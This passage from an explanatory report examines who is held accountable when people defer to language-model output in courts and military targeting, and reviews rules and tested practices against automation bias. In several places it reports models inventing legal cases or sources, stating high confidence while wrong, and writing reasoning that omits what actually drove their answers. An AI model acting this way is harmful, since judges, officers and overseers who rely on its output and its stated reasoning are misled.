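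Public blame came much faster in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she had been looking down before the crash, but she had no say in how the car's software worked.

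Not every user of a language model is a victim of this kind. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca had plenty of control, since they could have looked up ChatGPT's invented cases in minutes. An analyst whose superiors allow 20 seconds to approve a target has much less control.

A machine can also shield people from blame. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute that a commander who relies on their own judgement and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who followed an AI recommendation can say they used the most advanced tool available. Perhaps senior commanders will use this excuse more often, while junior operators will more often take the blame. Bo (2025) noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime involving AI-enabled targeting by May 2025, so there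 were no court cases to test this on.

### Lawyers, judges, clerks and vendors

Lawyers have the clearest responsibility. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The rule works well against invented cases. But a lawyer who reads a real case and adopts a model's misreading of it may still have made a reasonable inquiry. A client who loses as a result can sue for malpractice, but will usually have to prove that a competent lawyer would have won.

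American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, even when they make terrible mistakes. In Stump v. Sparkman (1978), the Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Immunity is useful because the loser of almost any case might otherwise sue the judge. The usual remedy is an appeal, in which a higher court can overturn the ruling and, in rare cases, assign a different judge, as the Fifth Circuit did after Henry Wingate's AI-assisted order. A successful appeal corrects the ruling but does not compensate anyone it harmed in the meantime. Misconduct complaints seldom help, because the authorities dismiss those that only dispute the merits of a decision.

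A clerk answers mainly to the judge, who can dismiss them. American courts generally extend the judge's immunity to clerks who help with decisions, and the public rarely learns which clerk worked on an opinion. In explaining their faulty rulings, Wingate pointed to a clerk and Julien Neals to an intern. Both accounts may be accurate, but neither the clerk nor the intern had authority to decide a case.

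Vendors are harder to hold responsible. Their terms of service usually tell users to verify the output, and a court may give such warnings weight. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Much like the rule for autopilots, such a warning makes any error that gets through look like the user's failure, because the vendor told the user to check everything.

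The European Union is extending its product liability rules to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive covers harms such as death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who lost a lawsuit because a model misstated the law.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

People accused on the basis of a computer record may have to show that the computer was wrong. The Horizon scandal in Britain shows how hard this can be. Horizon was accounting software, not a language model. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, and the sub-postmasters who ran local branches began using it in 1999. Bugs made it report shortfalls that did not exist. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought.

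Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, after the Law Commission recommended its removal. The courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

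Although the prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt in theory, in practice the accused needed evidence of a fault in Horizon, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the records containing it. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, tried repeatedly to get Horizon data for her defence. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

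In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. Two years later the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to prove otherwise. The Post Office had also failed to disclose problems it knew about, so the presumption was not the only cause of the convictions. But the old rule would at least have required it to produce evidence that Horizon was reliable. The sub-postmasters were also in a moral crumple zone, because they were nearest to a failing system and took the blame for it.

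The presumption would be an even worse fit for language models. Accounting software has malfunctioned if it reports a loss that never happened, but a language model can invent a source while working as designed. Proof that the model was working as designed would therefore be weak evidence that its output was true. A defendant who disputes an AI summary of a recorded interview needs the recording, and may also need the prompt and the model version. If the police have all of these and the court presumes that the summary is reliable, the defendant is in much the same position as Misra.

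### What counts as a war crime

To convict someone of a war crime, a court must usually find a guilty state of mind. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires intent and knowledge, which can include awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. For attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia allowed the lower standard of recklessness, meaning that the person was not certain of the result but accepted that it might happen. Negligence, a failure to take proper care, is generally not enough.

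Suppose a model's summary describes a school as a command post, and an officer approves a strike on it.

| What the officer did | State of mind | War crime of attacking civilians? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew it was a school and wanted to hit it | Intent | Yes |
| Saw a serious warning about the intelligence and accepted that the building might be a school | Recklessness | Yes under the Yugoslav tribunal's approach, but generally not under the ICC's |
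| Overlooked the warning through carelessness | Negligence | Generally no |
| Checked the sources and believed the summary | Honest mistake | No |

Automation bias will often put an officer in the third row. People who trust a system completely do not foresee that it may be wrong, so the more fully they defer to it, the harder it is to show that they knowingly took a risk. The standard also gives officers a reason not to find out how often a system fails. Coco notes that people disagree about how much users must understand about an AI system, since requiring detailed technical knowledge could be unreasonable.

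A commander who knew of a system's past errors may be easier to hold responsible. In one of Coco's examples, a general deploys an autonomous weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters, and it destroys a school. Coco thinks the general could be guilty under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard. An officer who knew that a tenth of the names on a target list were wrong, and approved the list after a glance, might be reckless too. A prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was unjustified, because almost every strike carries some risk to civilians. The UN investigators who called the Minab strike a war crime relied on a finding of recklessness, which might not be enough to convict an individual at the ICC.

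A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the ICC's statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes they should have known about. But liability normally requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a program has no guilty mind. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates". This would let courts hold commanders responsible for ignoring a dangerous system. The analogy is strained, though, because a commander cannot discipline software, and a human subordinate can refuse an unlawful order.

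Coco discusses the broader changes of punishing negligence or imposing strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for especially dangerous uses of AI. Either would make more convictions possible, but might also label people war criminals for mistakes that the system around them made likely. National military law offers a middle course because it can punish carelessness as a lesser offence. American service members, for example, can be court-martialled for negligent dereliction of duty.

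Bo is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that honest mistakes by human soldiers already go unpunished, so AI's effect on accountability is worrying only if it widens the existing gap. American practice supports him on the first point. The military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz hospital strike but brought no criminal charges, and it disciplined nobody over the Kabul drone strike. Bo accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She adds that AI involves more people in each decision, including programmers, testers and the workers who label training data. She cites Hathaway and Khan's account of how responsibility already gets lost. The specialist who estimates casualties feels pressed by the commander, the commander trusts the intelligence, and each can believe that the deaths were someone else's fault.

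### States and contractors

Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces, so a claimant does not always have to identify one person with a guilty mind. An outdated database, a misleading summary and a rushed approval could together show that the state failed to take the precautions the law of war requires. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) describes state and individual responsibility as different but complementary.

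The claimant must still show that the state broke a rule. Crootof points out that a true accident may involve neither a war crime nor an unlawful act by the state, and that even if a state is found responsible, individual victims may not be compensated. She argues for a separate way to compensate civilians for accidents, which would also give armed forces a reason to prevent them.

Enforcement is also weak, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655 and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. After the Kunduz strike it offered $6,000 to the family of each person killed, according to ProPublica. With both payments, the United States recognised the loss without a court having to decide who was at fault.

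The companies that build military AI face little legal risk from victims. Crootof writes that contractors are indemnified from product liability, so the burden of defects falls on taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians. Coco writes that makers of autonomous weapons typically owe no duty of care to the people who use them or to potential victims. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), the US Supreme Court protected contractors from some claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. The maker of a commercial language model might struggle to use that defence, because the government did not specify how the model should work. But a victim abroad would still face other obstacles, including secrecy.

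The Pentagon can hold a contractor to its contract or stop buying from it. Crootof argues that companies want to make dependable products because they want future contracts. That gives them a reason to satisfy the Pentagon, whose interests may not always match those of civilians near a target.

### Missing records and fewer investigators

All of these routes depend on evidence about what happened. The US military has said it cannot tell which of its strikes used AI. If that is true, declassifying its files would not provide that evidence. Evidence about court decisions is also incomplete, because judges' deliberations are confidential and a chat with a model need not appear in the case file.

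Investigators need more than a record of the final decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* gives the example of logs that record what an operator could see when approving a decision. Suppose a model's summary leaves out a report that a building is a school. If the log shows only that an officer pressed "approve", the officer looks careless. If it also shows the summary, the sources available and the time allowed, investigators can tell whether the officer ignored the report or never had a chance to read it. They also need the model's original output, because running the prompt again may not reproduce it.

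Someone must also examine the records. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon once had about 200 people working to reduce and investigate civilian harm, and that former staff said about 90% of this work was gone. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a few posts for the Iran war. The remaining advisers are less able to investigate a strike or use its lessons in training.

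Many of the programme's defenders had worked on it, so they had a stake in its survival. Its opponents argued that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. But a legal duty to protect civilians does not by itself ensure an investigation when something goes wrong. The Trump administration also fired inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing and failures inside government departments. The Pentagon needs approval from Congress to formally close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but Wes Bryant, a former adviser there, told ProPublica that it had no mission, mandate or budget.

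## Which rules and working practices reduce undue deference?

Most rules require people to check a model's output and stay responsible for it, but few specify how. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons does not appear to cover software that only advises. Some experimental evidence supports having people decide before they see a system's advice and training them on its failures. Both practices reduce errors without eliminating them, and hardly anyone has tested either on lawyers or officers who use language models.

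| Rule | Legal force | Covers software that only advises? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interim guidance for US federal courts (2025) | Advice | Yes |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales (2025) | Advice | Yes |
| Colombia's ruling T-323 (2024) | Constitutional Court judgment | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Law, but the duties described here start in December 2027 | Yes in courts, but military uses are exempt |
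| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Department policy | Apparently not |
| Political Declaration on military AI | Voluntary pledge | Yes |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Probably not |

### What courts ask of judges

The US federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, days after the faulty rulings in Mississippi and New Jersey. The guidance allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. It says they should independently verify any model output, and that those who use AI or approve its use are accountable for the work. Each court writes its own policy, and users need only consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

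The English guidance is more specific about tasks. It accepts AI for summarising text, preparing presentations and writing emails, but advises against using a chatbot for legal analysis, or for research that turns up material the judge cannot verify independently. This division is sensible because it keeps the model to tasks where the judge can spot a mistake. But judges must still read the underlying documents, so a summary saves them less time than it seems to.

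In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and put the answer in his ruling. In August 2024 the country's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because Padilla had consulted ChatGPT after reaching his decision and so had not let it replace his own reasoning. The court said that judges who use AI must disclose and explain the use and verify the output. It also ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which it did that December.

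It is reasonable to ask whether a judge reached a decision before consulting the model, but outsiders usually have to rely on the judge's account. Deciding first also does not correct a bad decision if the judge then asks the model for supporting arguments, as judges in Shenzhen did.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Article 14 requires developers to design such a system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Courts will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

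These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The Act's requirements depend on a system's intended purpose, so it is less clear what they are when a judge uses an ordinary chatbot. People can also be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

### Rules written for weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the standard has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

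The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This distinction can be hard to apply. In Just Security's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, leaving it unclear whether the original approval still covers each tank.

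The Department of Defense excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" from the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. If they are right, an officer who approves a target proposed by Maven counts as having selected it under the directive, however briefly the officer looked at it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would close this gap. It would be hard to decide where to stop, since a kill chain includes maps and message software that nobody wants to test as rigorously as a missile. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest the narrower step of adding guidelines on decision support to the directive.

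The Pentagon had an opportunity to do this in 2026, when President Trump's June memorandum gave it 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego 2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that Hegseth's January strategy had "apparently removed" the human-judgement requirement, but Just Security still described the requirement as Pentagon policy in July.

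Congress has considered writing some of these rules into law. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would involve. A more concrete bipartisan House bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

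Internationally, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has the broadest scope. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but nobody enforces it. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision on training, under which everyone who uses or approves the use of "military AI capabilities" should understand a system's limits well enough to judge its output in context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

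The talks in Geneva may eventually produce stronger rules. On 21 November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. A draft from May 2025 already included an instruction for states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, so the text would probably not apply to a program that gives an officer a list of targets.

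Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules are in place. The moratorium would cover decision support, but governments would have to agree on when a summary counts as the "basis" for a strike.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A vendor can also limit how customers use its model. Anthropic's contract terms ruled out two military uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon wanted both limits removed. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person involved, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do.

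The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. In its view, the law and the department's own policies already set the limits, and the government is responsible for applying them. This position also reflects a practical worry, because commanders need to know that a tool will keep working during an operation.

On 27 February Hegseth directed that Anthropic be designated a "supply chain risk", a label usually associated with suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage equipment. Human Rights Watch recounts that he quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products. OpenAI said the agreement still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued over the designation.

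Trump's June memorandum addressed the Pentagon's concern by requiring contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

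There are reasonable arguments for and against letting developers limit military use of their models by contract. It would be odd for a company to have a veto over lawful military operations, and companies can change their terms for commercial reasons. But the developer often knows most about where its model fails, and a contract is one of the few outside limits when the government's own standard is vague.

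But the dispute had little to do with deference. Anthropic objected to weapons that attack with no human involved, and Claude's reported work in Maven leaves a human to approve each strike. The term "any lawful use" also permits that work. Both sides' terms would let an officer approve a model's target after only a glance.

### Practices that researchers have tested

**Deciding before seeing the advice.** In the Spanish experiment on criminal cases, people who judged first did much better at the start, but changed many of their answers for the worse after seeing the machine's wrong rating. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested related designs on 199 people choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before a simulated AI made its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced but did not eliminate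 reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024) obtained a more worrying result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, where deciding before hearing advice did not protect participants from undue deference. Participants identified people in briefly shown images as enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's random opinion. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%.

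Judges might defer less to a model if they wrote down their own answer before seeing its output. They would then have to notice when they changed their answer, and an auditor could count how often this happened. But the practice takes time, because a judge can form a view of a 400-page file only by reading it. It therefore suits bail recommendations better than summaries, which are meant to save reading.

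**Training.** The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training was the reason. Older experiments isolate the effect of training better. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues trained some participants in a flight simulation specifically about automation bias. These participants followed fewer wrong instructions, but they still missed events that the aid had failed to report. Pairs did no better than individuals, so a second signature on a target or a draft order may not add much.

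Letting people watch a system fail may work better than telling them that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. A court could similarly show clerks real summaries that left out a crucial witness. The examples would need frequent replacement, especially in a military that wants to be able to field new models within 30 days.

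**Responsibility for accuracy.** Accountability rules may reduce undue deference, depending on what people must answer for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students missed fewer problems that the automated aid had failed to flag, and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. Making students answer for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors. Holding an officer accountable for the number of targets approved therefore probably won't help.

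**Stated confidence.** In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

Hedging helps only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong. Chatbots have rated their confidence at nine out of ten while misjudging contract law. A court or a military headquarters could test a model by asking it a few hundred questions with known answers and comparing its accuracy when it hedges with its accuracy when it doesn't.

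### Practices that are mostly recommendations

Nearly every rule tells people to check sources. In one experiment, links to sources helped people reject ChatGPT's wrong answers, but this result does not show that a mandatory check works in a busy office. The Delaware firm in *Leiske v. Kidd* required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and still filed invented quotations.

The wording of such a rule also matters. The House bill would require a "non-AI source" for each AI-generated target, but the old database entry for the school in Minab was written by analysts and would have met that requirement. Checking Maven against it would have confirmed the mistake. The second source needs to be recent and come from a different origin, such as a new satellite picture or a local business directory. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, which began in 2022, called for something closer to this,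 including real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced harm, but this is their judgement, not a measured result.

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for reviewing advice. Indirect evidence supports setting one, since a compulsory pause made Chinese judges less biased and waiting was among the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. But people can wait without thinking about the advice. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each of Lavender's targets, and attribute Israel's use of it to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If so, more time per name would not have solved the main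 problem.

A minimum review time only works with enough reviewers. At Iran's average of 342 strikes a day, half an hour for each would take 171 hours, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts. A commander without that many reviewers would have to strike fewer targets or break the rule.

Planting errors is more promising, because it measures whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A court could put false statements into practice summaries and see which ones clerks catch. It could even estimate how many real errors they miss. If the court plants P errors, and reviewers catch c of these and also find m real ones, the estimated number of real errors is

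$$R = \frac{m \times P}{c}$$

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also find nine real ones. There were probably about 15 real errors, so the reviewers missed about six. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, so planting only fake citations would overstate how well reviewers do. The estimate is also rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. In targeting, errors should be planted during exercises, where a missed error cannot kill anyone. No published trial seems to have tested this method on judges or targeting staff who use language models.

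Logs are needed to learn how often people defer to a model, though they do not prevent deference at the time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend them along with legal reviews, a named person accountable for each engagement, and careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage. They do not test these measures, though the experiment on accountability gives some support for naming an accountable person. They also recommend keeping the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can omit what influenced the model's answer, so a record of what the officer saw would be more dependable.

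### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can read every page of a file without getting tired, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. People who worked with it found more problems than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did by itself. Code is a favourable case because a programmer can often run it to check whether the criticism is right.

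The main weakness of using one model to check another is that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two leading models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts. A second model is probably most useful for checking narrow questions, such as whether a quotation appears in a judgment, and ordinary search software can answer some of those.

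Central Command has adopted a version of this remedy since the strike on Minab. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. The military has also added public information about civilian activity near targets and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before it authorises a strike.

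These changes address the right mistake, since software that compared the database with business listings and satellite images might well have caught the error. Such a comparison is a better check than having a second model reread the same entry. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a wrong entry could reappear in another plan unless somebody fixes it. Some defence officials and outside experts remain worried that bad intelligence could cause more deadly errors.

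People also have to act on the warnings, which commanders reportedly failed to do before Minab. More checks could produce so many alerts that people stop taking them seriously. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags nine of them along with a tenth of the correct ones. Only nine of its 108 alerts would be real. Reviewers who find that 11 of every 12 alerts are false may soon start dismissing them. Central Command could require a written reason for every dismissal, or block a strike until someone outside the planning team has cleared the alert, but the published changes include neither measure.

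There are also fewer specialists to do that work. In *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, Zhang (2026) describes AI as replacing the civilian-harm staff the Pentagon cut. A tool that finds discrepancies could make a small team more effective, but someone still has to decide whether a wall and a playground mean that a naval building has become a school.

According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They apparently spoke at the hearing listed on the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) page, with speakers from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Several of the speakers represent groups that campaign for tighter rules, but their concern fits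 the evidence from Minab. Pentagon officials answer that human commanders still make every decision to strike, but that would be true even if a commander approved every target without reviewing it.
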